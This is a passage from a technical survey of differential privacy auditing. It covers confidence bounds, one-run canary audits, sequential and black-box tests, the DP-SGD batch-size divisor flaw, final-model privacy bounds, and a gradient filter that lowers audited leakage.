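Some of this could be luck. The usual correction is the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the highest true rate that is still plausible given the observed count. If the false alarm rate were above 1.83%, 10 or fewer alarms in 1,000 runs would happen less than 2.5% of the time. The same method gives an upper limit of 63.05% on the miss rate. Each limit is wrong in at most 2.5% of audits, so both hold in at least 95%. Substituting them gives a lower limit on μ of 2.09 − 0.33 ≈ 1.76, which refutes the company's claim. At a false alarm rate of 1.83%, a 1-GDP mechanism allows at most 14% detection, but the limit on the miss rate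 implies detection of about 37% or more.

To get a limit on ε, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, and many other auditors rearrange the two inequalities that Kairouz and colleagues proved. Here the larger of the resulting limits is

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − β)/α) = ln(0.3695/0.0183) ≈ 3.0

at δ = 0.00001. But if the company had published only the matching pair for 1-GDP, (4.38, 0.00001), the same 2,000 runs would not have refuted it, because the pair allows about 80% detection at a false alarm rate of 1%. An audit of the whole curve can use any point where the attack works well. An auditor who also knows that the true curve has the form G_μ can convert the 1.76 back into a lower limit on ε, which comes to about 8.5.

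The number of runs limits what an audit can establish. Even if an attack made no mistakes in 1,000 runs on each of two neighboring datasets, the upper confidence limit on each error rate would be 0.37%, so the auditor could report a lower bound of at most 5.6 on ε, or 5.4 on μ. Early audits used millions of runs, which is practical for a noisy count but not for training a large neural network.

### Many canaries in one training run

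Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed in 2023 how to audit with a single training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a fair coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. After the run, the auditor uses the model to guess how each coin landed and may abstain when unsure.

Changing the result of one coin changes one record. Under ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, a guess is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), even if the auditor knows how all the other coins landed. For ε = 1, that is 73%. This limit holds for each guess whether or not the others are right. So even if the guesses depend on one another, the chance of at least k right guesses is no higher than the chance of at least k heads in the same number of tosses of a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. In 100 tosses, such a coin gives 81 or more heads less than 5% of the time, so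 81 right guesses out of 100 refute ε = 1 at the 5% level.

*PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's auditing software, explains that when δ is above zero, the method's bound gains an error term that grows with the number of canaries times δ. Adding canaries can therefore weaken the audit.

Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2024) bounded the number of correct guesses using the whole curve f instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. Melis and colleagues adopted this method for the Meta software and called it the tightest available. But Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* that neither method reaches the true privacy level of plain Gaussian noise, even in an idealised test.

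Xiang and colleagues use Blackwell's theorem to replace the mechanism with a pair of distributions whose trade-off function is exactly f. They prove that an auditor who guesses n coins from one training run can do no better than one who receives n independent draws, where each coin determines which of the two distributions its draw comes from. This removes the dependence between guesses without the penalty in δ.

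They then account for abstention, which the earlier bounds didn't. An auditor who answers only the easiest questions should be right more often. With 1,000 canaries at μ = 1, an auditor who guesses all the coins is right about 69% of the time, but the 200 most confident guesses are right about 87% of the time. Xiang and colleagues condition on the highest-scoring guess that the auditor discards. Given that score, the released guesses behave like independent tosses with the same known error rate, so the number of errors is binomial. Averaging over the possible scores gives the probability of seeing so few errors if the privacy claim were true.

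In the example, suppose the auditor gets 186 of the 200 guesses right. With a 1-GDP mechanism, this would happen less than 1% of the time, so the result refutes the claim. The pair (4.38, 0.00001) allows each guess to be right 98.8% of the time, so 186 right guesses are no evidence against it.

Xiang and colleagues compared the methods in simulations and on DP-SGD:

- With 100 canaries, a claim of (1, 0.01) and 10 wrong guesses, their method refutes the claim and the 2023 method does not.
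- For randomised response with ε = 3.2 and δ = 0.01, the 2023 method gives no useful limit beyond 100 canaries. Theirs stays close to the true value.
- For DP-SGD with 10,000 canaries and 5,000 guesses, theirs gives the highest lower limit of the three methods in every setting.

The method improves the statistics but not the attack, so the lower bound on privacy loss stays low if the canaries are hard to detect. The auditor also needs enough control over training to insert records at random.

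### Stopping early

An auditor has to decide how many runs to do without knowing how large the violation is. The number needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance between the attack's error rates and the claimed curve, so detecting a serious violation might take 100 runs and detecting a subtle one 100,000. To be safe, auditors tend to use far more runs than they need.

An auditor who checks the result after every run and stops at the first refutation cannot rely on ordinary confidence limits, because repeated checking makes a false refutation more likely. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard 5% test on data for which the hypothesis is true. If the test is repeated after every observation, it has about a 24% chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis within the first 200 observations, and would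 eventually always reject it.

The audit replaces the ordinary limits with wider ones that hold at all sample sizes at once. The estimated error rates fluctuate around their true values much like a random path called Brownian motion, and the wider limits come from a boundary that such a path has only a 5% chance of ever crossing. The auditor collects a small initial sample, picks a threshold, and then checks every ten samples whether the error rates plus this margin fall below f. The 5% limit is approximate, but it is accurate after about 50 initial samples. If the chosen test has true error rates below f, the audit eventually finds the violation, and it needs at most a logarithmic factor more samples than an auditor who knew the right number in advance.

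Kutta and colleagues tried their audit on programs that publish an average but use the exact number of records where they should use a noisy one. At claimed ε values of 0.01 and 0.1, the audit detected the bug after 61 to 115 samples on average. A sequential test for (ε, δ) guarantees, which another team developed in parallel, needed 264 to 920. Kutta and colleagues caution that the two tests check different things and that the comparison covers only a few mechanisms.

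They also trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 canaries and a proved guarantee of μ = 1.4. They ran the sequential test on 250 random resamples of the canaries' scores. The test never refuted 1.4, refuted 1.2 about 35% of the time, and refuted 1.1 more than 99% of the time, using fewer than 3,000 scores on average. It needed only a few hundred to refute 0.8. All the resamples came from a single training run, so these figures don't include variation between runs. The audit also can't show whether the gap between 1.1 and 1.4 comes from the canaries or from slack in the proof.

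### Estimating the curve of an unknown mechanism

In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only outputs and doesn't know what kind of noise the mechanism uses. In 2025, Askin, Kutta, Dunsche and others proposed estimating the whole trade-off curve. The auditor collects outputs from both datasets, estimates the two probability densities, and uses their ratio in place of the true likelihood ratio. Varying the threshold on this ratio then gives the estimated curve.

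The auditor next looks for the point on this curve that is most likely to refute f. Askin and colleagues choose the point farthest below f vertically. Kutta and colleagues measure the distance diagonally, because both error rates are uncertain. This uncertainty forms a square around the estimated point, and the auditor can refute f only if the square's upper right corner lies below f.

The guarantees for density estimates hold only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Shi and Ma (2025), in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, give a test whose false accusation rate has a proven limit at any sample size, for any mechanism with numerical outputs. It sorts the outputs and tries every rule of the form "say 'present' above t" or "below t", with a margin large enough to cover all of them at once. A follow-up paper with a third author, Shi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *When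 Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?*, uses a smaller margin, which for a 5% false accusation rate and n samples from each dataset is

η = √(ln 80 / (2n)).

For n = 1,000, η is 4.7 percentage points. In the earlier example, an auditor who had tried every threshold on the same runs would have to add 4.7 points to both observed error rates. The lower limit on μ would fall from 1.76 to about 1.2, which is still high enough to refute the claimed value of 1.

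The same formula gives the smallest violation an audit can reliably find. If the claim is μ = 1 and the mechanism adds Gaussian noise, an audit with 1,000 samples for each of the two neighboring datasets will detect a true μ of 1.58 or more at least 95% of the time. With 100,000 samples for each, the threshold falls to 1.05.

### Which curves finite samples can tell apart

The limit on false accusations needs no assumptions about the mechanism, but catching violations requires some. Shi, Wang and Ma consider an auditor who must distinguish mechanisms whose curve lies on or above f₀ from mechanisms whose curve falls below a lower curve f₁ somewhere. They prove that, without assumptions, the worst-case false accusation rate and the worst-case rate of missed violations add up to at least 1, which is no better than ignoring the data and tossing a coin. This is true for any number of samples and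 however far apart f₀ and f₁ are, as long as f₁(0) is above zero.

An audit can miss a complete loss of privacy. Suppose a mechanism publishes a random number from a list of a trillion, drawing from one secret half of the list when Alice is present and from the other half when she is absent. Anyone who knows the halves can always tell whether she is present, so the true trade-off curve is zero. An auditor who doesn't know the halves and has 1,000 outputs from each dataset will almost certainly see 2,000 different numbers, as they would if the mechanism ignored Alice and used the whole list. The floating-point flaw that Mironov found is somewhat similar, because the revealing information is in the last digits and an auditor who smooths the outputs into two densities would miss it.

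Testing becomes possible if the auditor knows roughly what the best attack looks like. Suppose the sets of outputs that the best rules label "present" all belong to a known family. Shi and colleagues prove that a useful test exists if the family's VC dimension is finite, and that none exists if it is infinite. The VC dimension measures a family's flexibility as the size of the largest set of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset.

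For Gaussian or Laplace noise on a single number, the best sets are half-lines, meaning all values above or below a threshold. Half-lines can pick out any subset of two points but cannot pick out only the middle one of three, so their VC dimension is 2. If the best sets are more complicated, an auditor who tries only half-lines still won't flag a mechanism that meets its privacy guarantee, but may miss one that violates it. Shi and colleagues extend the result to sets that a simple family can only approximate.

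Even half-lines cannot detect some violations. They require a separation between f₀ and f₁ that is impossible when f₁ starts at 1, as all Gaussian curves do. A mechanism that publishes Alice's record once in a million runs has a curve that starts at 0.999999, below the starting value of every Gaussian curve, but no feasible audit would detect the difference.

### Auditing without a training run

Outsiders usually can't insert canaries into a commercial model's training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing a finished model with two sets of examples, one known to be in the training data and one known not to be. Old Wikipedia pages might serve as members, and pages written after training as non-members.

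The members and non-members differ for reasons unrelated to the model. In an example from the paper, the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023. An attacker could tell them apart by vocabulary and topic even if the model's output were a constant that leaked nothing. An ordinary one-run audit would wrongly count the attacker's success as leakage from the model.

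Cebere and colleagues therefore estimate a propensity score for each example, the probability that it is a member, judging from its content alone. They offer two corrections. One treats the difference between the sets as a separate mechanism that has already leaked some information about membership, and uses the composition rule to remove its share. For example, if both leaks were Gaussian, with μ = 1 for the sets alone and μ = 1.5 for the sets and the model together, the model's share would be μ = √(1.5² − 1²) ≈ 1.12. This correction can be too cautious when the sets differ a lot.

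The other correction adjusts each guess separately. By Bayes' rule, a guess of "member" for a book with a propensity of 90% is right 90% of the time with no leak, and up to 96% of the time at ε = 1, so a right guess about such a book is weak evidence of a leak. For a book with a propensity of 50%, the same ε raises the limit from 50% to 73%.

Cebere and colleagues tested the approach on a noisy sum, on image classifiers, and on GPT-2 Small trained on Wikipedia text. The non-members in the last two tests were artificially generated. Ignoring the difference between the member and non-member sets could produce false lower limits. The corrected limits were valid, and they were above zero on both the images and the text.

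The method assumes that the examples are independent draws and that the propensity estimates are good. Cebere and colleagues allow for estimation error by resampling and use a check to reject bad propensity models. If the propensity model overlooks a real difference between the sets, a zero-run audit can produce false evidence of a leak in a private model, whereas a weak attack makes a standard audit miss a leak.

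### A mistake in the analysis of DP-SGD

Wang and colleagues used audits to test a guarantee that many researchers had relied on. In a common form of DP-SGD, the program includes each of the N records in a batch with probability q and divides the noisy sum of clipped gradients by a batch size. The standard analysis covers the noisy sum and ignores the division, as if it were post-processing.

Dividing the noisy gradient sum by the batch size is post-processing only if the divisor is the same on both datasets. Abadi and colleagues' original algorithm divides by the expected batch size, Nq. If neighbouring datasets differ by the addition of Alice's record, N is one larger when she is included, so the program applies a different map to each dataset. Other versions divide by the actual batch size, which also depends on whether Alice is in the batch. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing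 the batch size in advance and comparing datasets of equal size.

The divisor affects the noise as well as the gradients, and the noise appears in every parameter. For example, a dataset might have four records without Alice and five with her, with every record in every batch and noise of standard deviation 1 on each of 100 parameters. Dividing by 4 leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and dividing by 5 leaves 0.2. An attacker can subtract the known gradients from the 100 published numbers, measure the spread of the results, and guess that Alice is present if it is below about 0.222. Both error rates are then about 6%. With the clipping threshold of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues use, the standard analysis gives μ = 0.1 for one round, which would keep at least one error rate above 48%.

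The leak grows with the size of the model because more parameters make the spread easier to measure, but the claimed guarantee doesn't depend on model size. A larger dataset makes the leak smaller because adding one record changes the divisor less.

Wang and colleagues audited one training round of four published methods and found that all four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. They used datasets of four and five records, models ranging from more than 20,000 parameters to more than a million, and 10,000 trials for each result. They chose tiny datasets and heavy noise to make violations easy to find, and their audit is too slow for large datasets.

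The results for realistic sizes come from calculation. In some settings, at a miss rate of 0.5, the guaranteed minimum false alarm rate is less than 0.2 under the corrected analysis, compared with more than 0.4 under the standard one. The corrected guarantee is exact when every record is in every batch. With random batches it may be too pessimistic, so the gap shows that the standard guarantee is unproven, not necessarily that there is a leak.

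Since version 1.0, Opacus, Meta's open-source library for private training, has divided by Nq rounded down to a whole number. At q = 0.005, adding a record usually leaves the rounded number unchanged, so the standard guarantee holds. But going from 140,199 records to 140,200 changes the divisor from 700 to 701, and Wang and colleagues calculate that the guarantee over 200 rounds can then be weaker than the one Opacus reports. An earlier audit by Cebere and other researchers found a privacy loss of about 2.5 on small datasets where Opacus calculated 1.2, but no such gap on large ones.

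The divisor leaks the number of records, which exposes Alice just as the clinic's exact total would. A developer can avoid the leak by dividing by a constant chosen without looking at the data. If N is public and neighbouring datasets differ by one replaced record, dividing by Nq is also safe, as long as the noise is large enough to mask a replacement.

Several earlier audits found no violation in DP-SGD. According to Wang and colleagues, those audits mostly tested versions that release the noisy sum without the division.

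## Releasing only the final model

The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees the model after every round of training. Most developers publish only the last model. Discarding the others is post-processing, so the proved trade-off curve still holds, but the true curve may lie well above it, in which case developers are adding more noise than they need.

### How much a noisy step erases

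The post-processing theorem guarantees only that a later step cannot increase the attacker's advantage. A strong data-processing inequality also limits how much of that advantage can survive the step. The limit is the step's contraction coefficient, the largest fraction of the difference between two input distributions that can remain after the step.

Suppose the clinic publishes only whether its noisy count exceeds 100.5. The answer is "yes" with probability 0.69 with Alice and 0.31 without her, a difference of 0.38. A program then flips the answer with probability 0.25. It outputs "yes" with probability 0.75 if the original answer was "yes" and 0.25 if it was "no", so the coefficient is 0.5. The difference for Alice therefore falls to at most 0.19. In this case it is exactly 0.19, because the probability of "yes" is now 0.595 with her and 0.405 without.

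The flip is randomised response with ε = ln 3. Any step that is ε-differentially private for every pair of inputs has a total variation coefficient of at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). Nuradha, George and Hirche (2026), in *Information Contraction under (ε, δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms*, extend this bound to (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). They also prove a sharper inequality, in which the reduction isn't a fixed fraction. At ε = ln 1.5, the clinic's yes-or-no answer needs a δ of 0.229. A fixed coefficient bounds δ after the flip at 0.086, but the sharper inequality bounds it at zero. Zero is correct, since after the flip neither answer is more than 1.47 times as likely on one dataset as on the other.

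Gaussian noise has a coefficient of 1 if its inputs can be any numbers, because two inputs a million apart remain easy to tell apart after the noise is added. The coefficient is below 1 only if the inputs lie in a bounded range. For a range of width D and noise with standard deviation σ, the coefficient for δ at a given ε equals the δ(ε) of a Gaussian release with μ = D/σ. If the clinic clipped its noisy count to the range 98 to 103 and added fresh noise with a standard deviation of 5, the coefficient at ε = 1 would be 0.127, and the clinic's δ would fall from 0.127 to at most 0.016.

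The true δ is far smaller. For any draw of the first noise, the two cut-off figures, with and without Alice, are at most 1 apart. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 to them therefore gives 0.2-GDP, which means a δ of about two in a hundred million. The coefficient, however, has to allow for inputs that are 5 apart. To get good bounds for training, a proof should keep track of how far apart the two models can actually be.

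### Why composition gives a bound that grows as √t

Bok and colleagues do this for noisy gradient descent, a simple relative of DP-SGD in which every example takes part in every step. Suppose two training runs start from the same model, but run A includes Alice's record and run B has a different record in its place. From the same point, one step of A and one step of B land at most s = L/(nσ) apart, in standard deviations of one step's noise. Here L limits how far one example's gradient can differ from its replacement's, n is the number of examples and σ is the noise level.

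The composition proof works backwards from the last model. It removes the last step at a cost of μ = s, then the step before at the same cost, and so on. It can't stop early, because the two runs are known to agree only at the start. The squares of the costs add, so after t steps

μ = s√t.

The bound on privacy loss grows without limit as the number of training steps increases, because the proof adds up the full privacy loss from every step, even if later steps have nearly erased an earlier step's effect.

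### A third run between the two

Shifted interpolation adds a third run, which exists only in the proof. It starts from run B's model at some step τ and ends at run A's model at step t. In between, it follows

X̃ₖ₊₁ = λₖ₊₁·φ(Xₖ) + (1 − λₖ₊₁)·φ′(X̃ₖ) + Zₖ₊₁,

where φ and φ′ are the gradient steps of A and B, Xₖ is run A's model, X̃ₖ is the third run's model and Zₖ₊₁ is the noise that run A draws. The weight λ rises to 1 at the last step. The proof then compares the third run with run B instead of comparing A with B. The last models are the same as before, but the third run and B agree at step τ, so the backward argument can stop there.

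The cost depends on the gap z between run A and the third run. They share their noise, so the gap has a fixed upper limit. Each step multiplies the gap by at most c, a factor that depends on the loss, and adds at most s. The proof then closes a part a of the gap:

zₖ₊₁ = c·zₖ + s − aₖ₊₁.

Closing a distance a, again measured in standard deviations, gives a privacy loss of μ = a. The gap has to be zero at the end, and the total privacy loss is the square root of the sum of the a² values.

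For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola in every direction, c is below 1 if the learning rate is small enough. The proof can then start at τ = 0 with no gap at all. An early difference shrinks by c at every later step, so it is cheapest to close most of the gap near the end, with each a larger than the one before by a factor of 1/c. Adding up the squares gives

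μ = s · √[ (1 + c)/(1 − c) · (1 − c^t)/(1 + c^t) ].

Bok and colleagues prove that this is exact for learning rates up to 2/(M + m), where M and m are the largest and smallest curvature of the loss. No smaller value is possible because, when the loss is a parabola, both final models are normally distributed, and dividing the distance between their means by their standard deviation gives the same formula.

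The table shows μ for s = 0.1.

| Steps | Every model published | Only the last, c = 0.99 | Only the last, c = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 10.00 | 1.41 | 0.44 |

As c approaches 1, the formula approaches s√t and the advantage disappears. For example, c = 1 when the loss has constant gradients. Alice's record then pushes the model the same way at every step, so after t steps the push is t times as large but the noise is only √t times as large. The last model therefore reveals as much as the whole sequence.

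For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the bound levels off only if the trainer keeps the model within a bounded region of diameter D. The third run then has to start late, because runs A and B are never more than D apart and the proof can close that distance gradually over the last steps. Bok and colleagues' bound for this case is within a constant factor of the best possible, and it is tighter than the composition bound once training lasts more than 4Dn/(ηL) steps, where η is the learning rate.

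Earlier proofs that the privacy loss levels off used Rényi divergences. For strongly convex losses, the new result halves the Rényi bound. The Rényi divergence of a Gaussian release is proportional to μ², and μ is inversely proportional to σ, so a trainer can meet the same guarantee with half the noise variance. Converting from Rényi divergences to (ε, δ) loosens the bound further, so the gain in ε is larger still. On a regularised logistic regression for MNIST digits, with δ = 0.00001, Bok and colleagues compared three ways of accounting for the same 50 passes through the data. Composition gave ε = 30.5, the best Rényi bound gave 5.8 and theirs gave 4.3. Their bound for 100 passes was 5.6, still below the Rényi bound for 50, and the extra passes raised test accuracy from 90.1% to 90.9%.

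*High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) also concludes that a tighter privacy bound on the final model allows better accuracy at the same level of privacy. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* applies Bok and colleagues' lemma to devices that train a model together without a central server.

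### A loss function that hides nothing

Neural networks have non-convex losses, and for such losses, releasing only the final model does not in general improve privacy. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a loss for which the final model leaks as much as all the models together.

The model has one parameter. Its higher digits store a running total of the evidence about Alice, and the rest holds the newest noisy value. At each step the gradient does three things:

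1. It separates the running total from the newest value.
2. It computes the logarithm of the newest value's likelihood ratio.
3. It adds the result to the total and removes the raw value.

At the end, the attacker reads the total from the last model. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the attacker needs only that total, so withholding the earlier models hides nothing useful. Because clipping limits what any one example can contribute, the construction spreads each update over a dataset of ten billion zeros, with a single 1 as Alice's record.

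Annamalai ran DP-SGD with this loss 10,000 times, half of them with the extra record, at proved ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. The audited ε matched the proved one in every setting. The estimates have no confidence limits, but the construction of the loss explains the match. This means no tighter guarantee can hold for all loss functions. Annamalai leaves open whether one holds for the losses people use in practice.

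### Audits of the last model

Earlier audits of ordinary networks had found much less leakage from the final model than the proofs allow, either because the proofs were loose or because the attacks were weak. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, showed that weak attacks were at least part of the reason.

Earlier auditors added a mislabelled image to the training data and measured the model's error on it, but such an image may produce gradients well below the clipping threshold. Cebere and colleagues instead insert a gradient directly, with the largest norm clipping allows and all of it in one parameter, and then measure how far that parameter moved over all of training. They choose the gradients before training starts, so the attack never uses an intermediate model.

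With this gradient in all 250 steps, the audited ε matched the proved ε for two image classifiers on CIFAR-10. In a large network, the real examples spread their gradients over so many parameters that the auditor can use almost any parameter. In a network with 68 parameters, trained on housing data, the auditor had to simulate training and pick the parameter that moved least. Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding the intermediate models gives no extra privacy to a record that takes part in every step. Their crafted gradient points in the same direction at every step, so this is an instance of the constant-gradient case.

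When they inserted the gradient only at every fifth or twenty-fifth step, the audited ε was lower than the proved ε because noise from the steps in between hid part of the signal. To see whether a stronger attacker could recover it, they let the attacker design the loss as well. The crafted gradient appears only in the first of 25 steps. In the remaining steps, the loss produces the largest gradient that clipping allows, in a direction that depends on which side of a threshold the model is on.

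Each push is B/σ times as large as the standard deviation of the noise, where B is the batch size. If the batch is large relative to the noise, the pushes carry the first step's evidence through to the end, and the audit matches the proven bound. If it is small, some of the evidence is lost, but the leakage levels off above zero. Under a convex loss, the leakage would keep falling, roughly as 1/√t. So when the loss is non-convex, some trace of a person's record can remain even after further training with noise meant to delete it.

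Cebere and colleagues acknowledge that no real record is likely to steer the other examples' gradients this way. For small batches, then, there is good evidence that hiding intermediate models helps, but no proof that it does so for ordinary networks.

### Bounds that level off without convexity

Proofs do exist if the trainer confines the parameters to a bounded region. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, use the contraction coefficient θ of the noise on that region. In each round, at most a fraction θ of the old δ survives, and the chance p that Alice's example is in the batch adds at most pθ. Over T rounds this gives

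δ ≤ pθ · (1 − [(1 − p)θ]^T) / (1 − (1 − p)θ).

The loss can have any shape. With p = 0.001 and θ = 0.5, δ never exceeds 0.001, however long training lasts. This bound is still too large to be useful, because p is at least 1/n and a sensible δ is well below 1/n. A smaller δ requires a smaller θ, which means a larger ε or a smaller region.

Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, track distances instead. They require a bounded region and a Hölder continuous gradient, meaning one that does not change too abruptly. This is weaker than the usual smoothness condition. Without convexity, a gradient step can push two models further apart, so c is above 1, but the noise can still close the gap over enough steps.

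Suppose the region is 10 noise standard deviations across, s is 0.01 and each step can stretch distances by 1%. Chien and Li's formula then bounds the privacy loss by that of a Gaussian release with μ of about 1.6, for any length of training. The bound from composition exceeds that level after about 25,000 steps. If the training loss were convex, the formula's limit on μ would be about 0.63.

A region small enough to give a useful guarantee is too small for training a large model. In a model with a million parameters, the noise in a single step has a length of about 1,000 standard deviations, so a region 10 across leaves no room to train. With a region 1,000 across, the same formula gives a μ above 140. Cebere and colleagues similarly call Asoodeh and Diaz's conditions unrealistic for large networks. These theorems don't cover Annamalai's counterexample because they require a bounded region,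 and its running total needs room to grow.

*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) extends the approach to training methods that don't compute gradients. These methods save memory by measuring the loss at slightly shifted parameter values and moving the model along a few random directions. Other researchers have used them to privately fine-tune models with more than 60 billion parameters.

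The noise mostly follows the chosen directions, so the usual limit on distances holds only with high probability. Chien and colleagues build an auxiliary run between the two real ones and add to δ the probability that the limit fails. In their analysis, using more directions per step lowers the privacy loss at a fixed level of accuracy, but composition doesn't show this advantage. They too confine the model to a ball. For non-convex losses, they compute the bound numerically.

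### A filter that existing audits cannot see through

In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (August 2026), Modi and colleagues change the training so that audits find less leakage, but leave the proved ε unchanged.

Their filter scores each example by the largest entry in its gradient and, after each pass through the data, drops the highest-scoring examples in each class from later training. The filter uses the private data, so it is not post-processing. The guarantee still holds because an example's score depends only on that example and the current, privately trained model. Suppose the scores without Alice are 9, 7, 5 and 3, and Alice's is 8. Dropping the top two leaves 5 and 3 without Alice, and 7, 5 and 3 with her. The two datasets still differ by one record, so the next step of DP-SGD has the same guarantee as before. This argument would fail for a rule that used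 the dataset's average gradient, because Alice could then change everyone's score.

Modi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a similar network and a larger WideResNet on CIFAR-10, and a three-layer network on Purchase100, a dataset of customers' purchases. They trained for 100 passes over the data, and the filter removed between 6.5% and 10% of the examples. Each audit involved 400 models, half of them trained with a canary, and used only the final version of each. The table shows results for the small networks at a proved ε of 10 and δ of 0.00001.

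| Canary | Dataset | Audited ε, no filter | Audited ε, filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image altered to fool the model | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image altered to fool the model | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image along the data's least varied direction | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Image along the data's least varied direction | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |

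Test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in all six cases. With a blank image as the canary, the audited ε was close to zero at nearly every proved ε from 2 to 10 on MNIST and on the WideResNet. Results were less consistent on the purchase data, where the filter lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points at a proved ε of 10. The audited ε also rose at a proved ε of 6, though that rise may be due to chance.

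Two other attacks also did badly against the filter. The first uses only predicted labels. It had broken an earlier defence, detecting 28.5% of canaries at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but it detected only 0.95% against the filter in a test without DP-SGD. For the second, Modi and colleagues optimised a canary to evade the filter. The filter took about 17 passes to remove it instead of 6, but the audited ε was still zero.

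Attackers who control gradients directly still succeed. When 500 copies of a canary had gradients just below the filter's cut-off, the audited ε was 27.3 with or without the filter. In another attack, two groups of canaries cancelled each other out until the filter removed one group, and the audited ε rose from 4.4 to 27.3. These figures are for groups of hundreds of records, so they don't contradict a proved ε of 10 for a single record. Attempts to get the same effect with real inputs failed because the attackers could not control the size of the gradients throughout training.

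Modi and colleagues accept that the near-zero results have two possible explanations. One is that filtered training may really leak less than the proof allows. The filter removes unusual records before the model memorises them, and a developer who computes the gradients and publishes no checkpoints can prevent the gradient attacks. After the filter removed the outliers, a check for newly exposed records found none as exposed as a canary in unfiltered training.

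Alternatively, the audits may be missing the leak. Auditors choose canaries that stand out, and the filter removes whatever stands out, so once the canary is gone an audit has little left to measure. The remaining 90% or more of the records go through the same clipping and noise as before. The definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those in which Alice's gradients always stay just under the cut-off. The filter does nothing for such a pair, so the worst-case curve has probably moved very little. The filter may still protect the unusual records that current attacks detect most easily, but these audits are not enough for a developer to promise that protection.
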